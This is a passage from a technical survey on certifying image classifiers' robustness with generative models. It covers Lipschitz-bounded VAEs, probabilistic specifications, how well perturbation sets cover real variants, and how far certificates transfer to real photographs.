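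Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, let the user choose the probability. A VAE is $(r, \epsilon)$-robust to a change $\delta$ of the image $x$ if

$$P\big(\|G(z') - G(z)\| \le r\big) > \epsilon,$$

where $z'$ is a random code for $x + \delta$ and $z$ is an independent random code for $x$. In this definition $\epsilon$ is a probability and not the size of the change. The size appears in the robustness margin $R$: the condition must hold for every $\delta$ shorter than $R$.

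Camuto and colleagues had already derived an approximate bound on the margin for $\epsilon = 0.5$:

$$R \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\sigma_{\min}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the encoder's smallest spread, $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction of the unchanged image falls within $r$, and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. The numerator is the radius from randomized smoothing, with the encoder's own noise as the smoothing noise. Dividing by $\|J\|_F$ converts a distance between codes into a distance between images. With $\sigma_{\min} = 0.2$, $p = 0.95$ and $\|J\|_F = 2$, the margin is about $0.2 \times 1.64 / 2 = 0.16$.

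This bound is a good diagnostic, since in the paper's experiments it rose almost in line with the margins estimated by attacking the models. It is not yet a certificate, because $J$ describes the encoder only very close to $x$. For a ReLU encoder the approximation is exact if the whole margin lies within one linear piece, but someone would have to check that it does. The derivation also assumes that the attack changes the mean code but not the spread.

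### Lipschitz limits on the encoder and decoder

Barrett and colleagues obtain a margin that holds for every image by limiting how much the networks can stretch distances. A function is $M$-Lipschitz if its outputs are never more than $M$ times as far apart as its inputs. Suppose the decoder is $a$-Lipschitz, the encoder's mean is $b$-Lipschitz, and the spread is a fixed vector $\sigma$. The proof then has four steps:

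1. The decoder stretches distances by at most $a$, so the two reconstructions are within $r$ whenever the two codes are within $r/a$.
2. The difference $z' - z$ is normally distributed. Its mean has length at most $b\|\delta\|$, and its variances add up to $2\|\sigma\|^2$. The expected squared distance between the codes is therefore at most $b^2\|\delta\|^2 + 2\|\sigma\|^2$. Barrett and colleagues use the looser value $b^2\|\delta\|^2 + 4\|\sigma\|^2$.
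3. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with a probability of at most its average divided by the threshold. The codes are thus further apart than $r/a$ with a probability of at most $(b^2\|\delta\|^2 + 4\|\sigma\|^2)/(r/a)^2$.
4. Requiring this to be at most $1 - \epsilon$ and solving for $\|\delta\|$ gives the margin:

$$R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|^2}.$$

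With $r = 8$, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $a = b = 5$ and $\|\sigma\| = 0.1$, the term $(r/a)^2$ is 2.56, so

$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{0.5 \times 2.56 - 0.04}}{5} = \frac{1.11}{5} = 0.22.$$

The margin shrinks quickly as the networks' constants increase. It is 0.11 when both constants are 7 and 0.05 when both are 10.

Markov's inequality gives a loose bound when the user wants a high probability. At $\epsilon = 0.99$ the expression under the root is negative, so the formula certifies nothing. Barrett and colleagues therefore give a second bound based on the tail of the chi-squared distribution, which the sum of squared normal variables follows. With ten latent coordinates and the same constants of 5, this bound gives a margin of about 0.13 at 99% probability. If we remove the noise by always using the mean code, the margin is deterministic and equals $r/(ab) = 0.32$.

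More encoder noise lowers Barrett and colleagues' bound, because they count the noise as extra distance between two random reconstructions, but it raises Camuto and colleagues' bound, because there the noise masks the shift in the latent code. In the experiments, the amount of noise mattered much less than the Lipschitz constants.

### Results on MNIST

Barrett and colleagues enforce the limit by making each layer's weight matrix orthonormal, so it cannot stretch its input, and then multiplying the layer's output by a constant. For a three-layer network with $M = 5$, that constant is the cube root of 5, about 1.7. They replace most ReLUs with GroupSort, which sorts values within small groups, because ReLUs make a network with such tight limits too inflexible. They ran all their experiments on a 2017 laptop.

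They then searched for the most damaging changes to MNIST digits and estimated the true margin from the size at which attacks began to succeed. Every estimate was above the proved bound, as expected, and most were well above it. In one example, a Lipschitz VAE still reconstructed its digits properly after changes of length 3, more than ten times the margin calculated above. On average, the Lipschitz VAEs also withstood larger attacks than a standard VAE.

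The certificate covers only small input changes but allows large damage to the reconstruction. A margin of 0.22 lets one pixel change by 22% of its range, or all 784 pixels by about two brightness levels each. Turning 64 black pixels white gives a distance of 8, and a typical MNIST digit is only about 9 away from a completely black image, so a reconstruction could lose most of the digit and still satisfy the certificate. At $r = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, with the same constants, the margin falls to 0.11, and a distance of 4 is still visible.

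Making a VAE more robust also worsens its reconstructions. Barrett and colleagues found Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 useful, because lower values degraded reconstructions too much and higher values left the models about as easy to attack as ordinary VAEs.

The limits also change the latent space. A Lipschitz VAE has to place the codes of different digits further apart to distinguish them, so the codes spread far beyond the standard normal distribution and leave gaps. Points on a segment between two codes may then decode to meaningless images, which a certificate over the latent space needs to avoid. Raising $\beta$ brings the codes back together. Khan and Storkey suggest filling the gaps with "mixup", which trains the VAE so that the average of two codes decodes to the pixel-by-pixel average of the two images. This made their VAEs less sensitive, but it trains the decoder to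 produce superimposed images, so it is a poor choice for certifying robustness to a turned head.

For latent-space certificates, the encoder's limit may be more useful than the full theorem. It ensures that, as with a flow, a latent ball around $E(x)$ contains the codes of all images close enough to $x$. With $b = 5$, a ball of radius 0.5 contains the code of every image within 0.1 of $x$. A change smaller than 0.1 therefore cannot push the code out of the certified set, although the attacked image itself may still not be among the decoded images.

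### Requirements that hold with high probability

Other work certifies the decoder. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) bounds the reconstruction error of an MNIST VAE over a box of codes around an image's own code. It uses semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that can account for how pairs of neurons vary together. The reconstruction had to stay within a distance of about 6.4 of the image, and each proof took up to seven hours on one graphics card. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) proposes a requirement that also involves the encoder, which is that the expected reconstruction error should be small for every input in a ball around an image.

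Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, treat the latent noise as part of the specification. They point out that a model with normally distributed codes can produce garbage for extremely large codes, so a requirement that must hold for every code would nearly always fail. They ask instead that

$$P\big(c^\top f(x, z) + d \ge 0\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

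where $f$ is the decoder, $x$ is its conditioning input, $z$ is a standard normal code, and the linear expression is positive when the output breaks the requirement. Sampling can estimate this probability for one $x$, but it cannot give a strict bound for all of them.

The method first confines $z$ to a box and computes bounds on every layer. From these it derives a linear function $g + \nu^\top z$ that is at least as large as the expression for every $x$ in $X$ and every $z$ in the box. A linear function of normal variables is normal, so the probability that it is positive is $\Phi(g/\|\nu\|)$. Adding the probability that $z$ falls outside the box gives a bound on the total chance of failure. If $g = -3$ and $\|\nu\| = 1$, the linear function is positive with probability 0.00135. If the box extends from −4 to 4 in each of ten coordinates, $z$ falls outside it with probability about 0.0006.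 The requirement therefore fails at most about 0.2% of the time. Gradient descent adjusts the box and the linear function to make the bound as tight as possible.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested this on a neural process, a network that learns a distribution over functions from a few known points. They trained one with three hidden layers of 64 units on cumulative distribution functions, which never decrease. For narrow ranges of the input, they proved upper and lower limits that the output stays within at least 99% of the time. These limits rose with the input, as expected for functions that never decrease.

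They left conditional VAEs and GANs to future work. If $f$ were a conditional VAE's decoder joined to a classifier, the same inequality could bound the share of all fog codes on which a particular wrong class beats the right one. That would be more informative than a certificate over a small box of codes. But a single linear function has to cover nearly the whole latent distribution, and the bounds on a deep image decoder would probably be very loose over such a large region.

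### Larger image models

These proofs are far from covering the encoders of current image generators. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Changing each by one brightness level would be invisible, but it gives a change of length 3.5, which is more than a margin of 0.22 would cover.

Calculating a Lipschitz constant after training does not help much. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz bounds gives a valid constant, but for a deep network trained without constraints the product is usually enormous, and the margin shrinks in proportion. Many of these encoders also contain attention layers, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. Constraining the constant during training avoids both problems, but Barrett and colleagues could not get it below about 5 without spoiling handwritten digits, and photographs contain much more fine detail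 that could be lost.

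## Does the perturbation set contain the real images it stands for?

No theorem guarantees that a learned perturbation set contains every real image it stands for, but researchers can measure how close it comes on images they already have. Let $R(x)$ be the real variants of a photograph $x$, such as every picture a camera could take of the same street in fog, and let $S(x)$ be the perturbation set. $S(x)$ can omit images in $R(x)$, or include images that could never occur or that should have a different label.

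If the perturbation set leaves out real images, a successful proof is weaker because the classifier may fail on the missing ones. Extra images in the set mostly make proofs fail, sometimes because of images no camera would take. If an extra image should have a different label, a successful proof shows that the classifier doesn't respond to a real change. Enlarging the latent set reduces the number of missing images but usually adds extra ones.

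In practice, it is enough for the set to contain a close approximation of each real image. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because two photographs of the same foggy street differ in their sensor noise, which a small decoder cannot reproduce.

### Wong and Kolter's two properties

Wong and Kolter say a learned set should have two properties. The "necessary subset" property limits omission by requiring that, for a clean image $x$ and a real variant $\tilde x$, some image in $S(x)$ lies within a chosen distance of $\tilde x$. The "sufficient likelihood" property, which matters mainly for generating training data, requires that the model give $\tilde x$ a high enough probability when it draws codes at random from the latent set.

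They prove that a conditional VAE with a low training loss has both properties. For the first, suppose that codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for the pair $(x, \tilde x)$ reproduce $\tilde x$ with an average squared error of $e$, summed over the pixels. Let $r$ be the radius of a ball that contains a share $1-\alpha$ of standard normal codes, and let $K_i$ be twice the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's in coordinate $i$. Then there is a $z$ with

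$$\|z\| \le B r + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i} \quad\text{and}\quad \|G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) - \tilde x\|^2 \le \frac{e}{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $B$ limits how much wider the encoder's spread can be than the prior network's. Its square is the larger solution of $b - \ln b = 1 + K$, where $K$ is the largest $K_i$.

The proof has two steps:

1. A share $1-\alpha$ of the encoder's codes lies within $r$ of its mean, measured in its own spread. If every code in that region had an error above $e/(1-\alpha)$, those codes alone would push the average above $e$. At least one of them must therefore do better.
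2. A low KL divergence keeps the encoder's distribution close to the prior network's. The means are at most $\sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$ apart in units of the prior network's spread, and the factor $B$ converts the radius $r$ to the same units. Adding the two distances gives the bound on $\|z\|$.

If a model has eight latent coordinates, as those of Wu and colleagues do, with a KL divergence of 0.5 in each, and $\alpha = 0.1$, then $r = 3.66$, $B = 1.77$ and $\sum_i K_i = 8$. Some code within 9.3 of the centre therefore reproduces the variant with an error of at most $1.11\,e$.

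### What the theorems leave open

Wu and colleagues certify much smaller sets. If the largest is a box, it contains only about one in 2,200 of the model's codes. Even with a KL divergence of zero, the argument in step 1 then allows an error of 2,200 times $e$, so it guarantees practically nothing. The radius in the theorem is small only compared with the whole latent space, so Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as providing a close code within a small radius for any pair from a real shift.

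The theorem also depends on the loss for one particular pair, but training lowers the average loss over all pairs. If the average squared error is 10, one pair in ten could still have an error of 100. Someone who has the pair can calculate its loss, but could just as well decode the latent code and compare the pictures directly. The theorem is more useful as a reason to expect the training method to work than as a guarantee for a new photograph.

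The perturbation set does not cover shifts that were absent from the generative model's training data. A model can have a low loss on fog and snow but be unable to produce a wet road.

The theorem for the second property bounds the average error over random codes in the latent set, but the bound includes a constant factor that grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and with $r$. In the example above, this factor exceeds $10^{26}$ for a single coordinate, so the bound is numerically useless.

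### Measured omission

Wong and Kolter also measured the errors directly. For each held-out variant, they decoded the encoder's mean code, then used 50 steps of gradient descent to search the latent set for a code with lower error. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel value, with the error of random codes from the set for comparison.

| Shift | Encoder's code | After search | Random code |
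|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, pixel noise | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Digits, rotated, rescaled and moved | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| Lighting, 125 by 187 pixels | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.049 |
| Lighting, 500 by 750 pixels | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.048 |

The digit errors are presumably on a stretched brightness scale, because noise of at most 0.3 per pixel cannot give a mean squared difference above 0.09. Errors within a row can still be compared. For pixel noise, the best code the search found was hardly better than a random one, so the model had not learned to reproduce particular noise patterns. It reproduced changes with some structure much better.

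If the photographs have pixel values from 0 to 1, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical pixel difference of about 0.07, or 18 brightness levels. That is small for a picture in heavy fog, but it is more than twice the radius of the standard CIFAR-10 ball.

These figures are for the full latent sets, with a radius of 28 for the corruptions. A smaller radius excludes some types of corruption entirely, because they lie farther from the centre than others. Wong and Kolter found that a radius of 5 keeps all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow. Their certificates at a radius of 3.9, which contains half the corruptions, are therefore almost useless to someone worried about weather.

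### Excess within the latent set

A low training loss does not limit excess. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error function that is zero except for a narrow spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. With $a = 100$, the average error over standard normal codes is below 0.01, but the error at the tip of the spike is 100, and verification has to cover the tip.

They choose the largest radius that the held-out data require, because they would rather include too much than leave out something an attacker could use. The drawback appears in their lighting model, where attacks on the classifier at the full radius of 17 found images with shadows dark enough to start hiding the objects. A person might not be able to name the material in those regions either, so a failure there is weak evidence against the classifier.

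### Why a continuous generator makes in-between images

Some excess is unavoidable when a latent set spans separate kinds of image. Segments, balls and boxes are all connected, meaning that they do not split into separate pieces. Neural network generators are continuous, and a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. The decoded set must therefore include images between the separate kinds, because otherwise the picture would have to jump from one kind to another somewhere along a path of codes.

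A segment from a face without glasses to the same face with glasses decodes to a path that has to include faint or half-drawn frames, although real people either wear glasses or don't. A smile detector should give the same output along the whole path, but if its output changed on a half-drawn frame, the proof would fail because of an image that never occurs. A glasses detector that is right at both ends must change its output somewhere between them, so a proof that its output is constant would show that it is wrong at one end. Peychev and colleagues recommend checking the versions with and without glasses separately, since partial glasses are not plausible.

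*Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) pointed out that a GAN can make in-between images rarer but cannot eliminate them. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (2020) proves that their probability is positive whatever the training method. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) calculates a minimum for that probability. Suppose the data consist of two equally common kinds of image at least a distance $D$ apart, and the generator makes both equally often and stretches distances by at most a factor $L$. The codes for the two kinds are then at least $D/L$ apart, and every code in the gap produces an image of neither kind. With normally distributed codes and $D/L = 0.1$, at least about 4% of the generated images are of neither kind. If $L$ is ten times larger, the minimum is about 0.4%.

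Someone who generates pictures for illustration can ignore the 0.4% that are bad. A deterministic certificate has to cover those too, but a probabilistic one can still hold despite them, as they are a small part of the fraction it bounds.

Diffusion models also produce in-between samples. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) trained one on numbers from a few separate clusters and drew 100 million samples. Some fell in the gaps between neighbouring clusters, with far more in narrow gaps than in wide ones.

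The argument does not apply to every visible change. Faces of all ages exist, so a path along an age vector need not cross a gap. Training a separate generator for each kind of image, as VeriFlow does for digits, also avoids most gaps.

### A test against known variants

Peychev and colleagues tested whether LASSI's fairness certificates hold for true variants that Glow did not generate. CelebA has no pictures of one person with different skin tones, so they used 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with six known factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Each object appears in 15 orientations, with everything else unchanged.

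The classifier had to name an object's colour, one of ten, whatever its orientation. To encourage reliance on orientation, Peychev and colleagues removed training images until five of the colours appeared only in the first seven orientations and the other five only in the last seven. They built the latent set from 49 attribute vectors, each turning an object from one of the first seven orientations to one of the last seven. For each of 300 test images, they then checked whether the classifier gave the same answer in all 15 true orientations.

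| Network | Accuracy | Certified | Inconsistent across true orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32.0% | 0% | 69.3% |
| LASSI | 100% | 81.3% | 0.3% |

For LASSI, 0.3% of 300 images is one image, and the method did not certify any of that image's 15 versions. All of the roughly 244 certified images had consistent answers.

This is the most direct test of its kind in the experiments covered here, but it had little chance of exposing a false certificate. If LASSI had assigned its certificates at random, the one inconsistent image would still have gone without one about 19% of the time. None of its 15 versions got a certificate either, which is somewhat stronger evidence, though versions of one object probably tend to pass or fail together. The plain network had plenty of inconsistent images but no certificates that could be wrong. A more demanding test would use a network with many inconsistent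 images and many certificates.

The test also compares the classifier's answers rather than the images themselves, so an image of a true orientation could lie outside the certified set and still be classified correctly, particularly by a classifier with 100% accuracy. 3D Shapes is an unusually easy dataset to cover, because a program drew every image from six factors and the researchers computed the attribute vectors from exact orientation labels on the full training set. Skin tone has no such labels, and a photograph of a face depends on far more than six factors. The result makes it plausible that certificates can transfer to true variants, but provides hardly any evidence that those for CelebA do. Peychev and colleagues warn that their certificates may not always hold in the real world, because Glow may be unable to generate every similar person.

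### Searching for the nearest code

Wong and Kolter's search is the most relevant measure of omission, because it tests the set for a particular photograph. It requires real variants of that photograph, which are hard to collect. It can also overstate how much the set omits, since gradient descent may miss the best code. For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the search started from the encoder's code and ended with a slightly larger error. A normalizing flow makes the search unnecessary, because its encoder returns the exact code.

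A small pixel error can still matter. A decoder that reproduces a foggy street but omits a distant pedestrian may have a low average error, even though the classifier needs to detect the pedestrian. The search also doesn't show whether the perturbation set contains images beyond those it is meant to represent.

### Precision and recall

Evaluations of generative models usually separate fidelity (how realistic the generated images are) from diversity (how much of the real data they cover). Low fidelity corresponds to excess and low diversity to omission. The common scores, precision and recall, are computed on features that a pretrained network extracts from each image. Each real image is surrounded by a ball whose radius is the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball. Recall swaps the roles of the real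 and generated images, so it is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image.

Recent work has found serious faults in these scores. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) encoded 5,000 photographs with Stable Diffusion's VAE, added noise to the codes and decoded them. The decoded images resemble a perturbation set because they come from codes near those of real photographs. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 at every noise level, even when the images were visibly damaged, because the damaged images still fell inside the large balls.

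Another test used real ImageNet photographs in place of generated images, to simulate a perfect generator. With the smallest balls ($k = 1$), precision was 0.51 and recall was about 0.50, and recall did not improve when the number of images rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Real images can therefore score about one half under some settings, even though damaged images can score perfectly under others.

Vashist and colleagues propose using the distances themselves: from each generated image to the nearest real one for fidelity, and from each real image to the nearest generated one for coverage. In the noise test, their fidelity distance rose from 31.4 to 35.0 as the damage increased. These values are hard to interpret alone, so they need to be compared with the distance between two sets of real photographs.

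*CADMA* (2026) addresses another fault, that a few generated images can make a large region look covered. Suppose four real images lie close together, with one generated image in the middle of them and three others far away. A score that counts the real images with a generated one nearby gives 100%. *CADMA* pairs each generated image with at most one real image, which gives 25%. In four tests where the right answer was known, its average error was 0.027, compared with about 0.21 for the two standard scores. This correction matters for a certificate about a fraction of the generator's output, but less for a deterministic certificate, which covers an image however rarely the generator makes it.

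Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, ran simple tests on six fidelity scores and six diversity scores. Every score failed many of the tests, and they conclude that none can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms. In one test, the real and generated data differed completely in one dimension and matched in many others, and no score behaved as it should. This is worrying for certification because an omission often involves a single property, such as a smile with a closed mouth. Räisä and colleagues attribute the failure to ordinary distance, in which many small differences outweigh one large one. The newer distances of Vashist and colleagues probably have the same weakness.

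*A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) argues for replacing the single precision and recall values with a full curve, which shows more about how the distributions differ. But the curve still describes the generator's output as a whole. Even with a perfect curve, a generator could cover foggy streets in general and be unable to add realistic fog to the street in one particular photograph.

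### Looking at the images

The simplest way to check for excess is to have people look at decoded images. Peychev and colleagues looked at decoded faces before choosing how far to move along each attribute vector. People notice a half-drawn pair of glasses or a change of identity that would not show up in a score, but they can look at only a few images, so they will usually miss a rare fault.

A failed proof is a better guide to where to look. Wu and colleagues suggest decoding each counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. If the picture is a realistic foggy street, the classifier needs improvement. If it is nonsense, the generator may need more training data in that region. This method finds excess images that block a proof, even very rare ones. It misses excess images that should have a different label if the classifier wrongly gives them the same one,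 because the proof then succeeds.

The verifier searches only images that the generator can make, so real images that the generator cannot make never show up as counterexamples. Finding them requires new photographs, preferably from conditions that the training data did not include.

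## What follows from a certificate when the generator is imperfect?

A certificate holds for every real image in the perturbation set, even if the generator also makes unrealistic ones. It does not cover real images outside the set. We can extend it to real images near the set if the classifier's margin is large and changes slowly as the image changes, but current classifiers and generators for photographs are far from meeting this condition.

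### Missing images and unrealistic images

Suppose a verifier checks every foggy version of a street that a generator can produce from a latent set. It either proves that the classifier is right on all of them or finds a counterexample. What either result implies depends on how the set of generated images is flawed.

| Fault in the set | Certificate | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Some real images are missing | Holds for the real images in the set, but the classifier may fail on the missing ones | Still a fault in the classifier, and there may be others among the missing images |
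| Some images are unrealistic | Holds for every real image in the set | Possibly an image no camera would take, so weak evidence against the classifier |

Most generators fail to produce some realistic images and also produce some unrealistic ones. The missing images are the main concern for anyone relying on a certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover them. A counterexample may be unrealistic, so anyone acting on one should check it first.

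Wong and Kolter have data on the missing images. They trained their CIFAR-10 generator on 12 kinds of corruption and kept three others (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for testing. They then smoothed classifiers in the latent space with three amounts of noise $\sigma$:

| Noise | Certified at radius 3.9 | Accuracy, learned corruptions | Accuracy, other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.84 | 0% | 92.5% | 84.2% |
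| σ = 1.22 | 15.3% | 92.6% | 83.9% |
| σ = 3.19 | 39.4% | 84.7% | 65.0% |

The classifier with the most certificates was the least accurate on the corruptions its generator had not learned. (The smallest amount of noise cannot certify a radius of 3.9 at all, so the 0% in the first row is there by design.)

### A condition for extending the proof

Suppose that

- every decoded image has a margin of at least $m$;
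- the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two images;
- every real variant lies within a distance $\beta$ of some decoded image.

Take any real variant and a decoded image within $\beta$ of it. The decoded image has a margin of at least $m$, and moving from it to the real variant lowers the margin by at most $L\beta$. The margin on the real variant is therefore at least $m - L\beta$, and the classifier is right on every real variant if

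$$L\beta < m.$$

With $m = 0.9$ and $L = 2$, the condition holds if $\beta$ is below 0.45. Multiplying all the class scores by ten multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by ten, so we can't interpret the size of a margin without knowing $L$.

An ordinary certificate proves only that the margin is positive, which leaves no room for error in the generator. To prove a margin of at least $m$, we can subtract $m$ from the correct class's score and run the verifier as usual. Some certificates, including those for fairness, prove only that the answer is constant. For these, $m$ is the gap between the two highest scores, and real variants get the same answer as the decoded images, though that answer may be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses this difference between a stable answer and a correct one.

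The argument also works for counterexamples. If the correct class scores $m$ below the top class on a decoded image, the classifier also misclassifies every real image less than $m/L$ away from it. A slightly blurred counterexample therefore reveals a real failure if some real image is that close to it.

### How often does the condition hold?

For the CIFAR-10 corruptions, Wong and Kolter's generator reproduced held-out images with a mean squared error of 0.005 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the squared distance between an image and its reproduction, summed over 3,072 values, is about 15.4, and the distance is about 3.9. With $L = 2$, the classifier would need a margin above 7.8 on every decoded image. That margin would still not be enough for all variants, because 3.9 is a typical distance and the condition depends on the largest one.

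$L$ is usually unknown, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a very large upper bound. For six layers that each stretch distances by up to a factor of 3, the bound for the scores is 729. Brau and colleagues show that the margin can change $\sqrt2$ times as fast as the scores, which raises the bound on $L$ to about 1,031. With that bound, a margin of 10 would cover only real images within about 0.01 of a decoded one.

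Some researchers build networks whose scores cannot change by more than the input does, which gives $L = \sqrt2$. For these networks, the certified accuracy at a radius $\beta$ is the share of test photographs whose margin is above $\sqrt2\,\beta$. This is the same inequality as the transfer condition, so published results show how often the condition would hold for a generator with error $\beta$. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the following for their best CIFAR-10 model, which has 512 million parameters:

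| Distance β | Typical error per pixel value (brightness levels) | Photographs with a large enough margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.6 | 81.7% |
| 0.28 | 1.3 | 68.6% |
| 0.42 | 1.9 | 55.8% |

For the condition to hold for even 56% of photographs, a generator would have to reproduce every image to within about two brightness levels. Wong and Kolter's error of 3.9 is nine times the largest distance in the table. They also report a lower error, 0.0006 per pixel value, for codes drawn at random from the encoder's distribution, but that gives a distance of 1.3, which is still three times the largest in the table. The percentages are optimistic because they describe clean photographs, while the condition depends on the smallest margin among all the decoded versions of a photograph.

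Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% of ImageNet photographs at a distance of 1. If the images have the usual 224 by 224 pixels, that distance corresponds to a typical error of less than one brightness level.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. $L$ allows for an error in the direction that harms the classifier most, but the generator's actual error may be a slight blur that hardly affects the scores. A classifier that fails the condition may still classify every real variant correctly, although this argument cannot prove it.

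### Certifying a ball around each decoded image

We can avoid $L$ by asking the verifier to prove directly that

$$f(G(z) + \delta) = y \quad \text{for every } z \in Z \text{ and every } \|\delta\| \le \beta.$$

This covers every real variant within $\beta$ of a decoded image. It is true whenever $L\beta < m$, and it can also be true when $L\beta \ge m$.

The extra term gives the verifier 3,072 more inputs for a CIFAR-10 image, which removes the advantage of a small latent space. For large $\beta$, the property may also be false for every useful classifier. For example, a picture in thick fog has little contrast, and if its pixel values have a standard deviation below 0.07, it lies within 3.9 of a uniform grey image. A foggy ship and a foggy aeroplane could both be that close to the same grey image, which the classifier cannot label as both.

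### When some variants are not covered

If a share $\gamma$ of real variants is farther than $\beta$ from every decoded image, the argument still applies to the rest, so the classifier is right on at least a share $1 - \gamma$ of all real variants.

An average error gives a poor estimate of $\gamma$. If the average squared distance is 15.4, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most a quarter of variants are farther away than 7.8. Lowering this bound to 5% would require raising $\beta$ to 17.5. Recording the distance for each held-out variant gives a much better estimate.

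If a probabilistic certificate leaves out a share $\eta$ of the latent codes, we cannot simply add $\eta$ to $\gamma$, because real variants may be concentrated around those codes. Suppose we match each covered variant to a nearby code, and the density of the matched codes is nowhere more than $k$ times that of the certificate's latent distribution. The classifier then fails on at most $\gamma + k\eta$ of real variants. With $\gamma = 2\%$, $\eta = 5\%$ and $k = 3$, the bound is 17%.

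### Does a learned specification only move the problem?

Wu and colleagues accept as an "obvious limitation" that their guarantee depends on the quality of the generative model. They respond that in formal verification, specifications often fail to match reality, and verification teams in industry keep revising them with product teams. They want people to check learned shifts and counterexamples in the same way, so that developers can improve whichever network is at fault and verify again. This should gradually remove unrealistic images, but it helps less with realistic images that the generator fails to produce.

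Mirman and colleagues let the user choose whether to trust the generator or the classifier, and use the trusted network to test the other. For example, the "no beard" prediction changes as a moustache is added. This is the classifier's mistake if the user trusts the generator to add only a moustache, but the generator's mistake if the user trusts the classifier to recognise a beard.

A user who trusts neither network can still check whether they agree. The road-scene benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* does this, although its stated purpose is to test generative networks. Agreement is weaker evidence when both networks were trained on the same data, as in Mirman and colleagues' work, because they may have learned the same mistakes.

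Peychev and colleagues concede that their fairness certificates may not hold in the real world. One reason, which would apply even to a perfect generator, is that codes outside the chosen segment may also decode to faces that a person would consider similar. A normalizing flow has a code for every image, so a certificate misses an image only when the chosen latent set excludes its code. Peychev and colleagues recommend that people inspect many more decoded images, and they expect better flows to improve the certificates.

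These concessions invite the objection that a learned specification leaves the user with two networks that nobody can vouch for instead of one. In Mirman and colleagues' face experiments, the decoder had three times as many neurons as the detector it was used to check. The two networks may also have the same gaps. If the training photographs include no wet roads, the classifier has not learned to handle them and the generator has not learned to produce them, so the proof can succeed without covering the case most likely to cause an accident.

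The usual reply is that input sets specified by hand are imperfect models too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that realistic data usually occupy only a small part of the input space, so a simple formula tends to include many inputs that never occur. Abu Zaid and colleagues add that a property stated for all inputs forces the verifier to consider meaningless noise, while one stated around test images depends on how good the test set is. A small ball around an image in pixel space also excludes nearly all foggy versions of that image.

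The reply is right about pixel balls but leaves the point about shared gaps unanswered. Handwritten sets also have contents that anyone can check. Subtracting two images shows whether one lies in a pixel ball around the other, whereas checking whether a learned set contains a photograph usually takes a search that may fail. A formula is the better choice for rotation or brightness, because it gives every true variant. No such formula exists for fog or ageing, so a learned set is a reasonable model there as long as someone measures what it leaves out.

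### Proofs compared with tests

Suppose a developer has 300 labelled photographs of foggy streets, drawn at random from the conditions in which the classifier will be used, and a clean photograph of each street. If the certificates and the transfer condition cover all 300, the developer can be 95% confident that they would cover at least 99% of such photographs, and therefore that the classifier would label at least 99% correctly.

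But the developer could run the classifier on the 300 foggy photographs directly, without a generator. The classifier is right on every photograph that the proof covers, so its score on this test is at least as high as the proof's coverage and may be higher. For estimating how often a classifier is right in real fog, testing it on real photographs is always at least as informative as measuring a proof's coverage on the same photographs.

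A proof is more useful than the test when the worst case matters. The test uses one foggy version of each street, while the certificate covers infinitely many, including rare ones and any that an attacker might choose. Testing on random generated images depends on the generator just as a proof does, but does not provide this coverage.

A proof also makes it easier to check new versions of a classifier. The distance from real variants to decoded images does not depend on the classifier, so the developer can measure it once and run a new proof after each round of training. By contrast, if the developer tests every version on the same 300 photographs and keeps the best one, the results gradually become too favourable.

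A statistical estimate from real images is more informative than a certificate when nobody has measured the generator's coverage, when the classifier is too large to verify, or when the decision depends on average performance. If a classifier is right on 97% of 2,000 independent foggy photographs, its accuracy under those conditions is probably between 96% and 98%. Wu and colleagues' certificates for 64 of 100 images in simulated fog do not support such an estimate. The quality of a statistical estimate depends on how the images were collected. Two thousand frames from 20 drives contain far less information than 2,000 independent photographs, and fog in one town may look different from fog in another.

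### What to report with a certificate

A reader needs the following to judge how far a certificate applies to real images:

- Generator: its architecture and training data, any changes made for verification, such as a new output layer, and whether the classifier learned from the same data.
- Latent set: its centre, shape and size, decoded images from its edge, and the share of held-out real variants whose codes lie inside it.
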